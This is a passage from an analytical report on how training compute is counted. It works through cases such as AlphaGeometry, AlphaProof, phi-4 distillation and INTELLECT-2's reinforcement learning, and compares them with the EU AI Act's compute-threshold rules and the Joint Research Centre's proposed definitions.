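| AlphaFold 3 with alignments | 47% |
| ESMFold2 without alignments | 50% |
| ESMFold2 with alignments | 53% |

The lead is only two percentage points in each of the first two results. Antibodies are also probably an easy case for a system without alignments, because each person's immune system develops its own, so related sequences contain little information about which antibody fits which target. ESMFold2 still gains three points from an alignment, and Biohub recommends adding one for difficult proteins. Biohub also trained ESMFold2 partly on structures from the AlphaFold database, so some of its accuracy comes from earlier alignment searches, as with ESMFold.

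### When the exchange pays off

ESMC learned about related proteins during training and stores that knowledge in its parameters, so its update compute includes the compute used to learn it. AlphaFold 2 gets much of the same information by searching a database, which update compute does not cover. ESMC used 110 times as much update compute as AlphaFold 2. Adding the initial model, the self-distillation predictions and the alignments roughly doubles the figure for AlphaFold 2 and lowers the ratio to about 50.

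The difference is much smaller in dollars: ESMC would cost less than six times as much as AlphaFold 2's runs and alignments combined. At 40% utilization, training ESMC would take about 166,000 H100-hours, or $500,000 at $3 an hour. AlphaFold 2's two runs would cost about $9,000 on the same chips, and its alignments $80,000. Most of the factor of 110 arises because neural networks perform far more FLOP per dollar than database searches.

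Training a large language model can still save money if people use it enough. At three core-hours per protein, an AlphaFold 2 search costs six cents, so skipping the search would save enough to pay for ESMC's training after about 8 million proteins. ColabFold's batch search costs about a twentieth of a cent per protein, which raises the break-even point to roughly a billion. Biohub has published 1.1 billion structures predicted with ESMFold2. These figures exclude the cost of running either network. ESMC also has other uses, such as designing new proteins, that would help justify its training.

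The break-even point in FLOP is about 3 billion proteins for the AlphaFold 2 search and nearly 400 billion for ColabFold's. The ColabFold figure is far more than the roughly 7 billion sequences that Epoch AI found in the main public databases. If only updates are counted, there is no break-even point, because the count leaves out the searches. A developer trying to stay under a compute threshold could therefore train a smaller network and give it a database to search.

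## Proof search and synthetic problems in mathematics

Very few mathematical proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so developers of theorem-proving programs have to generate most of their training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from random theorems that another program generated and proved. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, learned from its own attempts at contest problems translated into a formal language, and most of those attempts failed.

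### AlphaGeometry's random diagrams

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system that solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. A deduction program applies fixed geometric rules to a diagram and solves equations between its angles and lengths. When it runs out of new conclusions, a small language model suggests a point to add, which the deduction program can't do itself. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side, which divides the triangle into matching halves.

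DeepMind made the training examples in four steps.

1. A program builds a random diagram from simple constructions, such as placing a point at the middle of a segment.
2. The deduction program derives every statement it can about the diagram, usually within seconds or minutes.
3. For each statement, it works backward to find which points and steps the proof needs.
4. Some of those points appear in the proof although the theorem can be stated without them. The program moves them from the problem into the proof, so the language model learns to add them.

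DeepMind ran this on 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours, or 7.2 million worker-hours. Nearly a billion random starts produced about 500 million proofs. Only 100 million of these were distinct, and 9 million of the distinct proofs included an added point.

If each worker used one core, the usual conversion from core-hours gives 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The language model has only 151 million parameters, but DeepMind trained it for 11 million steps, including fine-tuning. Each step processed 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens on each of 32 TPU cores, so training used 5.8 trillion tokens and 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total-to-update ratio is about 1.03, or 1.2 with the most optimistic conversion.

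The ratio is low because training reused the data heavily. Over 90% of the 100 million examples were shorter than 200 tokens, so the full set probably came to 20 billion tokens or fewer. Training would then have gone through it at least 260 times, whereas AlphaGo Zero used each position about once.

The two parts would cost about the same. The core-hours would cost $144,000 at two cents each. The updates would take 16 TPU chips about 109 days at 33% utilization, or $125,000 at $3 per chip-hour. That is a long run for such a small model, so the estimate of update compute may be too high. Even with a fifth as many updates, though, the ratio would stay below 1.2.

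AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past IMO problems. The deduction program alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 with only 20% of the training data, and it also solved 21 when the search kept the 8 best suggestions in each round instead of 512.

### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof works on algebra, number theory and combinatorics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose core program checks every step. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which solves the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. Induction, for instance, replaces one goal with two, and the proof is complete only when both are solved.

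*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaProof. Given the current goals, a network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. DeepMind trained the network first on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. Those proofs were too few for it to reach Olympiad level, so DeepMind needed many more problems to train it on.

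A fine-tuned version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. It translated 60% of 50 IMO test problems correctly on the first try. DeepMind could also train on wrong translations, because each is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, or nearly two minutes of a TPU's time per statement, partly because DeepMind retranslated the same problems as the translator improved.

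In the main training stage, AlphaProof picks a statement and looks for a proof using a tree search similar to AlphaZero's. The network proposes six tactics at a time, Lean runs them, and the search continues from the most promising results. If the search finds a proof, the network trains on its steps and then guides later searches. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days.

### How little of that was updates

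The main stage of training consisted of 1 million updates, each on a batch of 4,096 proof steps, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. The part of the network that reads goals has about 1.2 billion parameters, and the part that writes tactics has about 2 billion. If every goal filled the 1,024 tokens allowed in pre-training, the updates took 3.4 × 10²² FLOP. DeepMind measured its budget in TPU v6e chips, each of which peaks at 918 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the updates would have needed about 1,100 TPU-days.

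| Stage | TPU-days | Updates to AlphaProof's network |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on text and code | 3,900 (estimated) | 3,900 |
| Human-written Lean proofs | 10 | 10 |
| Translating problems | 100,000 | None |
| Searching for proofs and learning from them | 80,000 | 1,100 at most |

In chip time, the ratio is about 75 for the main stage and 37 for the whole system. The ratio in FLOP is probably lower, because chips do less arithmetic per second when generating tactics one token at a time. If the search ran at 10% utilization, the main stage's ratio in FLOP would be about 20. These figures exclude the training of Gemini.

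Provers that don't use tree search have much lower ratios. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trained a small model that writes whole proofs and has Lean check them. Writing and checking 512 attempts took about 120 seconds, and one pass of updates took 70, so the ratio of total time to update time was 2.7. With three passes over the same attempts, it was 1.6.

Lean runs on CPUs, but checking proofs also takes up accelerator time because the accelerators may have to wait for the results. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) estimates that one training run took 400 H100-hours with standard checks. Limiting each check to 13 seconds cut that to 270.

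### Attempts that leave nothing to train on

DeepMind trains AlphaProof's network only on searches that succeed, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn from every game it played, because every game has a winner. Hubert and colleagues don't report what share of attempts failed, but it must be at least half, because AlphaProof picks at random between trying to prove a statement and trying to disprove it, and at least one of those is always impossible.

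The share of compute spent on failures is higher still, because a successful search stops when it finds a proof, while a failed one uses its entire budget. AlphaProof's search budget starts at 250 simulations and rises by 17% for each recent failure on the same problem, up to 16,000, so the longest searches are on statements it has repeatedly failed to settle.

Even a successful proof search discards nearly all the tactics it generates. At six tactics per simulation, 250 simulations can produce 1,500 tactics, but if the proof has ten steps, the network trains on only ten of them.

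AlphaProof uses failed searches to decide which problems to try next and how long to search. Failed searches are also unavoidable, since nobody knows in advance which searches will succeed. Leaving out discarded data would remove more than half of the search compute from AlphaProof's total, although the system could not have been built without that compute.

### Training during use

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it is given the problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof then repeats the cycle of searching and learning on these variants and the original problem. The easier variants give it proofs to learn from when it can't yet solve the original.

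| Average compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a North American contest for undergraduates. The IMO set contains 258 problems, so increasing compute from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem used about 116,000 more TPU-days and solved about 11 more problems. Each extra solution took roughly 10,000 TPU-days, or over $700,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

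DeepMind used this method at the 2024 IMO. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each of the three took two to three days of extra training. AlphaGeometry 2, a newer version of AlphaGeometry, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

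The extra training is hard to classify as either training or use, because it changes AlphaProof's parameters while the system is working on an answer. The supplement lists more update steps for this extra training (2.5 million) than for the main stage (1 million), apparently because one run covers many problems.

The amounts of compute are also similar. At 500 TPU-days per problem, the IMO set, the Putnam set and a set of 244 easier problems called miniF2F together took about 345,000 TPU-days. That is nearly twice the 180,000 TPU-days that DeepMind spent on translation and the main training stage.

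AlphaProof's training compute could therefore be 180,000 TPU-days if the count stops when the general system is finished, or about 525,000 if it includes everything that later changed the parameters. The copy trained for each problem could also count as a separate model, each with a total of 180,500 TPU-days. But DeepMind trained on the variants of many problems together, so one copy may have learned from all of them.

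If the developer deletes the copy afterward, it has used a lot of compute to answer a question, but if it keeps the copy and starts the next problem from there, the same work is more training. The chips and the program would be the same in both cases, so an inspector who saw only the machines couldn't tell which it was.

### Specialized provers and general models in 2026

Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* listed AlphaProof as the record holder but treated it separately from general language models because it can only write Lean proofs. Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind then each scored 35 points at that contest. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a language model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI system to get a perfect score, in July 2026.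 General models are also used for research. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented an internal frontier model's new results on open problems, along with Lean versions of proofs.

Large language models now do very well in Lean too. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that Seed-Prover, which is built on a large language model, solves 99.6% of miniF2F, the same share as AlphaProof with 500 TPU-days per problem. *h1* (2026) tested several models on 100 Putnam problems and measured the average cost, including failures. Leanstral 1.5, a model specialized for Lean, was the cheapest choice for solving up to 72 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, cost more but solved 99.

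General models are already good enough and cheap for some work. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) used them to prove every theorem in a set about the correctness of computer programs. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. At $3 per chip-hour, AlphaProof's 500 TPU-days per problem would cost $36,000, though Olympiad problems are probably much harder than most of these theorems.

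### Where the spending has gone

People who use general models to prove theorems don't need to translate millions of problems or train a prover, so their spending has moved to search at the time of use, where they pay for each attempt. *Numina Fuse* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematics into Lean, reports that proof search was the system's largest cost. It compares models on 52 lemmas by dividing total spending, including spending on failures, by the number of lemmas solved. This cost varied more than tenfold among models of similar accuracy. The system therefore uses cheap models to search and a frontier model to direct them.

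Failed attempts still account for much of that compute, and further attempts help less and less. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) cites diminishing returns from extra rounds in AxProverBase, a program that has a general model revise its proof repeatedly. *h1* compares AxProverBase with a newer system, also called h1, that edits an existing proof in small steps. AxProverBase wrote about 6 million tokens per problem, while h1 wrote about 0.6 million, although it read more than five times as many.

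The evidence of a shift is much weaker for model developers. General models also learn from generated attempts at problems, but developers rarely publish how much compute they use to generate them, let alone the share for mathematics. Data generation for provers may have become part of training general models rather than shrinking. AlphaProof's benchmark tests took more compute than its main training, so heavy use of compute at inference isn't new.

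Such comparisons depend heavily on what they include. NanoProof, a small prover that Kripner and Straka based on AlphaProof's design, solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including 16% for the final test. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, assuming its chips ran at peak speed and counting extra training on all 244 miniF2F test problems. That is 63,000 times NanoProof's total, or 17,000 times if only AlphaProof's main training stage is counted. NanoProof spent no compute on translation because it used a public set of translated problems, and nobody has disclosed how much compute went into making that set.

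Provers that start from a general model can seem to need little compute for a similar reason. BFS-Prover, which searches for proofs with a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen, solves 73% of miniF2F. Kripner and Straka estimate that pre-training its base model took 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2,000 times NanoProof's total. Developers leave this pre-training out of the budgets they report for such provers. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small model with good search could match a large one at equal compute. The total-to-update ratio doesn't help answer that question for a system that only sends requests to an existing general model, because such a system has no update compute of its own.

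## Specialized models trained on the output of larger models

BFS-Prover is one of many specialized systems built by training a general language model further on mathematics, code or another field. The material for that further training often comes from language models too, in one of these ways:

- In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In the strict sense, it learns the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher would choose.
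- Synthetic data in this setting is text that a model writes, such as worked exercises. The student trains on it like any other text.
- In reinforcement learning, the rollouts are the model's own attempts at problems, which a program or another model scores.

Counting only the compute used to update the final model leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and run it for the student. In reinforcement learning, it also leaves out generating every attempt, including those the developer discards. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Including the teacher's training would give DistilBERT a total-to-update ratio of about 34.

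### The arithmetic of generated text

A model with N parameters uses 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it, so generation adds a third to the compute used for updates when the model trains once on everything it generates. If it keeps only the best 10 of every 100 samples, generation takes 3.3 times as much compute as the updates.

A larger teacher multiplies the cost of generation but not of the updates. For a teacher with M parameters and a student with N, where the developer keeps a share a of the text and trains on it e times,

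total-to-update ratio = 1 + M / (3 × N × a × e)

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and M and N count only those. With one pass over the data, the ratios are:

| Who writes the text | Developer keeps everything | Developer keeps 10 of 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| A teacher ten times its size | 4.33 | 34.3 |

The formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which can exceed all the rest. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 100 billion parameters, which was trained on 10 trillion tokens.

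| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Ratio with this and the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the student | 6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Writing the text, with none discarded | 2 × 10²³ | 4.3 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10²⁴ | 104 |

Epoch AI writes in an article on GPT-5's training compute that training compute is hard to pin down partly because it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count toward the smaller one. One option is to divide the compute among the users, as with a public chemistry dataset. If the teacher's training compute were divided equally among a hundred students, each student's share would still equal the compute used for its own updates.

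### Synthetic data in phi-4

Microsoft's phi-4 is a small general language model, but it leans heavily toward mathematics and science. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Its main teacher model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, or 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

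Microsoft's synthetic datasets contain about 400 billion tokens, so the estimate works out to 5.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A model using 260 billion parameters per token would need that much compute to write the datasets once. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, and a smaller teacher could have used the same amount by writing more than Microsoft kept. The methods Abdin and colleagues describe generate a lot of text that isn't kept. For some questions, a model wrote several answers, and Microsoft dropped the question if the answers all agreed (too easy) or had nothing in common (too hard or unclear). Models also criticized and rewrote their own drafts.

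The ratio for pre-training is only about 1.25 because Microsoft reused the text, training Phi-4 on its main synthetic set 13.8 times. Generating new text for every pass could have taken two or three times as much compute as pre-training. Reuse doesn't seem to have harmed Phi-4, unlike OpenAI Five. In smaller trial runs, 12 passes over the synthetic data gave better results than 4 passes plus enough new web text to make up the difference.

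Later in training, Microsoft used a method that discards far more generated text. It looks for single tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct answer by having a model finish the same solution many times from different points. In one illustration, Abdin and colleagues sampled 529 completions after each token of a solution. Each training example consists of the text before such a token, one good next token and one bad one. Phi-4 trained on about 250,000 of these examples, and a count of training updates would leave out almost all the work of finding them.

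Phi-4 also outperformed its teacher, GPT-4o, in some areas. It scored 80.4 on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 74.6 for GPT-4o, but 3.0 on a test of factual recall where GPT-4o scored 39.4. The teacher's training compute would therefore overstate some of the student's abilities and understate others.

### Generated environments and discarded attempts

Models can also write the problems. Epoch AI reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the general model Kimi K2, had models generate training environments, including descriptions of software tools, tasks that require them and rubrics for scoring the results. Any later model could practice in these environments, but Kimi K2's attempts at the tasks are more like the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. If a rule mentions only "synthetic data", it is unclear whether the environments count.

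INTELLECT-2, a 2025 model for mathematics and code, is one of the few specialized models with a published split of operations between generation and training. Prime Intellect made it by applying reinforcement learning to QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors generated the attempts on their own GPUs, and a central cluster updated the model. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that generation took about 4.5 times as many operations as training. The total-to-update ratio for this stage is therefore about 5.5, and an inspector at the central cluster would have missed about 82% of the stage's compute.

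By the formula above, a ratio of 5.5 corresponds to training once on about one in 14 of the tokens generated.

Much of the waste comes from how the model learns. INTELLECT-2 made 16 attempts at each problem, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, none scores above average and the model learns almost nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases. Jaghouar and colleagues kept generating attempts until they had a full batch of groups with mixed results. They expect generation's share of compute to grow as models move to harder problems, where successes are rarer.

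All this compute raised the score on a 2024 US mathematics contest only from 76.6 to 78.8, probably because QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. Gains can be much larger when the starting model has had none. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the same contest from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The size of this stage, however a developer counts it, is a poor indicator of how much the model improved.

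### Why generation takes most of the time

When every attempt is used once, generation takes a quarter of the operations but usually most of the chips' time. A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must read all the parameters it uses from memory, and it performs only two operations per parameter. In training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

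A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB in 16-bit numbers. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second from memory, so reading all the parameters once takes 19 milliseconds. The chip could perform 1.9 × 10¹³ operations in that time, but writing one token needs only 6.4 × 10¹⁰, or 0.3% of that. Writing hundreds of attempts in parallel makes much better use of each read. But the chip must also store and reread the results from each attempt's earlier tokens, which can grow to tens of gigabytes for a single long attempt.

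Attempts of uneven length waste more time because, in many systems, the next update can't start until the longest attempt is finished. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *History Rhymes* that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

Several other groups have measured the share of time spent on generation. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) covers three models in production at Moonshot AI, including Kimi K2. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with shorter answers. *REVO* (2026) covers a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it.

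| Measured by | Model or task | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Mathematics | 91% |
| He and colleagues | Code | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B, which also reads images | 63% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |
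| *REVO* | Distillation, one update per batch of text | About 70% |
| *REVO* | Distillation, ten updates per batch of text | 32% |

Answer length explains much of the variation. He et al. allowed up to 16,000 tokens per answer, and the share rose above 95% when they allowed 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a lower share, 70%, at 16,000 tokens, so the software and the task also matter.

For Kimi K2, updates took 10% of the time, so the ratio was 10 in chip time. If Moonshot trained once on every attempt, the ratio was only about 1.33 in FLOP, and the chips did roughly 26 times fewer operations per second while generating than while training. The distillation runs had the same gap between time and operations. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher 4 billion, so each token took 3.4 billion operations to generate, 8 billion to score and 10.2 billion for the update. Generating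 was therefore about 16% of the operations but 70% of the time.

Faster generation can even increase the number of operations. He et al. and Qin et al. both use speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them all in one pass. The model does extra arithmetic on the guesses it rejects, but it reads its parameters less often. He et al. report that their full system makes training up to 2.6 times faster. A developer using speculative decoding would report less chip time but more FLOP for the same training data.

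### Ord's argument about inference

Inference, which means running a trained model, can also make up for training after a model is finished. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could break compute thresholds. The argument starts from evidence that ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Part of that evidence is the Hex experiment by Jones. From this comes a rule of thumb:

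effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in training compute, so it would perform almost like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A training-compute threshold between those two figures would not cover the first model.

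Ord accepted from the start that there is a limit to how much extra inference helps, but expected companies to keep raising this limit. A later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), is more cautious. It argues that inference may weaken thresholds without making them useless, because models with more training also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable.

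### Testing the exchange rate

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) tested the argument on public data. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports compute limits. Ruiloba Portilla combined test results and token counts from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The study grouped the models by training compute and by the number of tokens they wrote during a test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

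To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or about 25 times as much. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, close to the 15 that Jones found in Hex.

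Either figure supports Ord's exchange rate. Under the 0.7 rule, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 27 times as much inference compute. The disagreement is about how much training compute inference can replace. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period, and that models with more training scored higher at any number of tokens. Extra inference could therefore make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute but not a thousandfold one. However, the point at which scores level off has generally moved to higher token counts over time, as Ord expected.

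The rate also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using tools to help customers.

These results are weak evidence for any particular number. The main exchange rate comes from one score on one test, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. The comparison is also between different models, so newer training methods could explain some of the gap. Tokens are an imperfect measure of inference compute, since larger models usually use more operations per token. If a model with a tenth of the training compute is about a third of the size, 25 times as many tokens would take only about eight times as many operations. Ruiloba Portilla also didn't study repeated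 sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a checker picks the best. AlphaProof and much of the work of generating training data depend on that kind of search.

### Models that write data for their successors

Ord also argues that developers could use inference during training. A developer could run a model with a lot of inference, train a new model to give equally good answers without as much inference, and repeat. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and cites AlphaGo Zero as proof that it can work. By Ord's count, AlphaGo Zero went through 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each. Language models might improve for only a few rounds, or only in fields such as mathematics where a program can check the answers. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company make the full process work for language models.

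Ruiloba Portilla's evidence on this is indirect. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that makes the best use of a given amount of training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging give factors from 27 to 32,000. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data, but companies would also want cheap models for their customers. Ruiloba Portilla therefore concludes only that the conditions for such a loop are in place.

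If a developer did build one, the compute total would depend on what counts as a separate model. AlphaGo Zero's larger run took about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, including self-play. If that run were treated as 1,160 separate models, each trained on its predecessor's games, the average would be 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per model, or 5 × 10¹⁷ counting only the training updates.

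## What existing laws and accounting proposals count

The European Union has the most detailed legal rules on what to include in a compute figure. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses compute thresholds for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The rules don't cover narrow systems, and the European Commission's examples of these include a model trained only to play chess or video games and one trained only to model weather or physical systems, even if each took 10²⁴ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero and the UMA models would therefore be exempt. The rules are still a useful reference because the Commission had to decide how to treat synthetic data, discarded samples and teacher models.

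### Two thresholds with two definitions

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

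Training compute has a different meaning at each threshold. For the lower threshold, an annex to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines defines it as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The upper threshold uses the Act's own term, cumulative training compute. According to recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this covers work that developers do before release to make a model more capable, for example pre-training it, fine-tuning it or generating synthetic data for it. The annex generalizes this to say that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

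The narrower definition probably spares small developers some record-keeping. It also fits how the Commission chose 10²³ FLOP. The Commission estimated the compute used for eight models with very roughly a billion parameters each, and for six of them it used 6ND, which covers only updates.

A model could in principle be below the lower threshold and above the upper one. For example, a model with an update compute of 9 × 10²² FLOP and a total-to-update ratio of 120 would have a cumulative compute of 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could still classify it as general-purpose, because the lower threshold is only indicative and a model below it qualifies if it can do a wide range of tasks. Such a model is unlikely to appear soon, because it would need a ratio above 100. The ratio for INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, for example, was about 5.5.

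The word "directly" is a bigger problem, because self-play games don't change any parameters, but a Go program has nothing to learn from without them. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues say that AlphaGo Zero's self-play does "directly contribute to parameter updates", which is almost exactly the Commission's wording for the lower threshold. If the Commission read the phrase the same way, AlphaGo Zero's figure would rise from 6.3 × 10²⁰ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10²³. AlphaGo Zero is exempt anyway, but a language model that learned mainly from its own attempts would not be.

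### What goes into the cumulative count

If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that isn't public, it must count the forward passes that generated the data, including data it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find those 10. Under this rule, the failed proof searches in AlphaProof's training would count in full.

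The wording fits language models better than simulators. A quantum-chemistry program doesn't make forward passes, so the rule on synthetic data doesn't literally cover a private version of OMol25, though the general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities probably does.

Developers must also include the compute used to produce any existing parameters they build on. For example, the developer of a theorem prover fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen would have to count the 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP that Kripner and Straka estimate for Qwen's pre-training. None of that compute would count if the developer instead trained a prover from scratch on text generated by Qwen, although much of the prover's ability would still come from Qwen's pre-training.

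The rule allows estimates to be off by up to 30% and requires developers to document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the upper threshold, without breaking the rule. This margin can be hard to meet. Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and operation-counting methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a developer that reports the lower figure could be off by 40%. Estimates converted from core-hours can be wrong by a factor of six or seven, so a company with private simulation data would have to measure the operations its simulator performs instead.

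### What the Commission leaves out

The annex lists several kinds of compute that developers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the parent model in distillation (the teacher)
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
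- experiments that improve the model only through what researchers learn from them
- repeating calculations to save memory

Some of these exclusions are hard to reconcile with recital 111, because developers train teachers and reward models to make other models more capable, which is the recital's test. The excluded compute can also be large. In the earlier example of a student with 10 billion parameters and a teacher ten times its size, updating the student and generating the teacher's text took 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, all of which counts if the text is private. Training the teacher took another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is excluded.

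The Commission does not count compute used to generate public synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the web, but the exclusion also covers data that the developer published itself, even though the developer knows how much compute it used to generate that data.

The difference between discarded data, which the annex counts, and failed experiments, which it excludes, is also small. If 1% of a batch of generated proofs is usable, the whole batch counts, but if none of it is usable and the developer gives up on the method, the batch is excluded as a failed experiment in data generation.

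The published record shows no change to these rules since 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned apps that create fake nude images. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to the compute thresholds. It gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models but describes the same threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page dates the official copy 18 July 2025, so the 2026 dates are probably mistakes.

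The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August.

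### The Joint Research Centre's two questions

Erben and colleagues wanted a definition that would survive new training methods, so they avoided a fixed list. For any technique whose status is unclear, they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the compute counts. Self-play counts under the second question because the search that recommends each move uses the latest version of the network. Distillation also counts under the second question when the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token, but only the teacher's forward passes are included, not its training. Active learning counts too, because the model's current weaknesses determine which data the developer adds.

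Synthetic data that any model could use meets neither condition. Erben and colleagues compare it to a human-written dataset, which adds nothing to a compute total. They also favor leaving it out for practical reasons, because an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. The compute behind each example also varies, since one developer may keep 1 in 10 generated answers and another 1 in 100. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, came from 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute.

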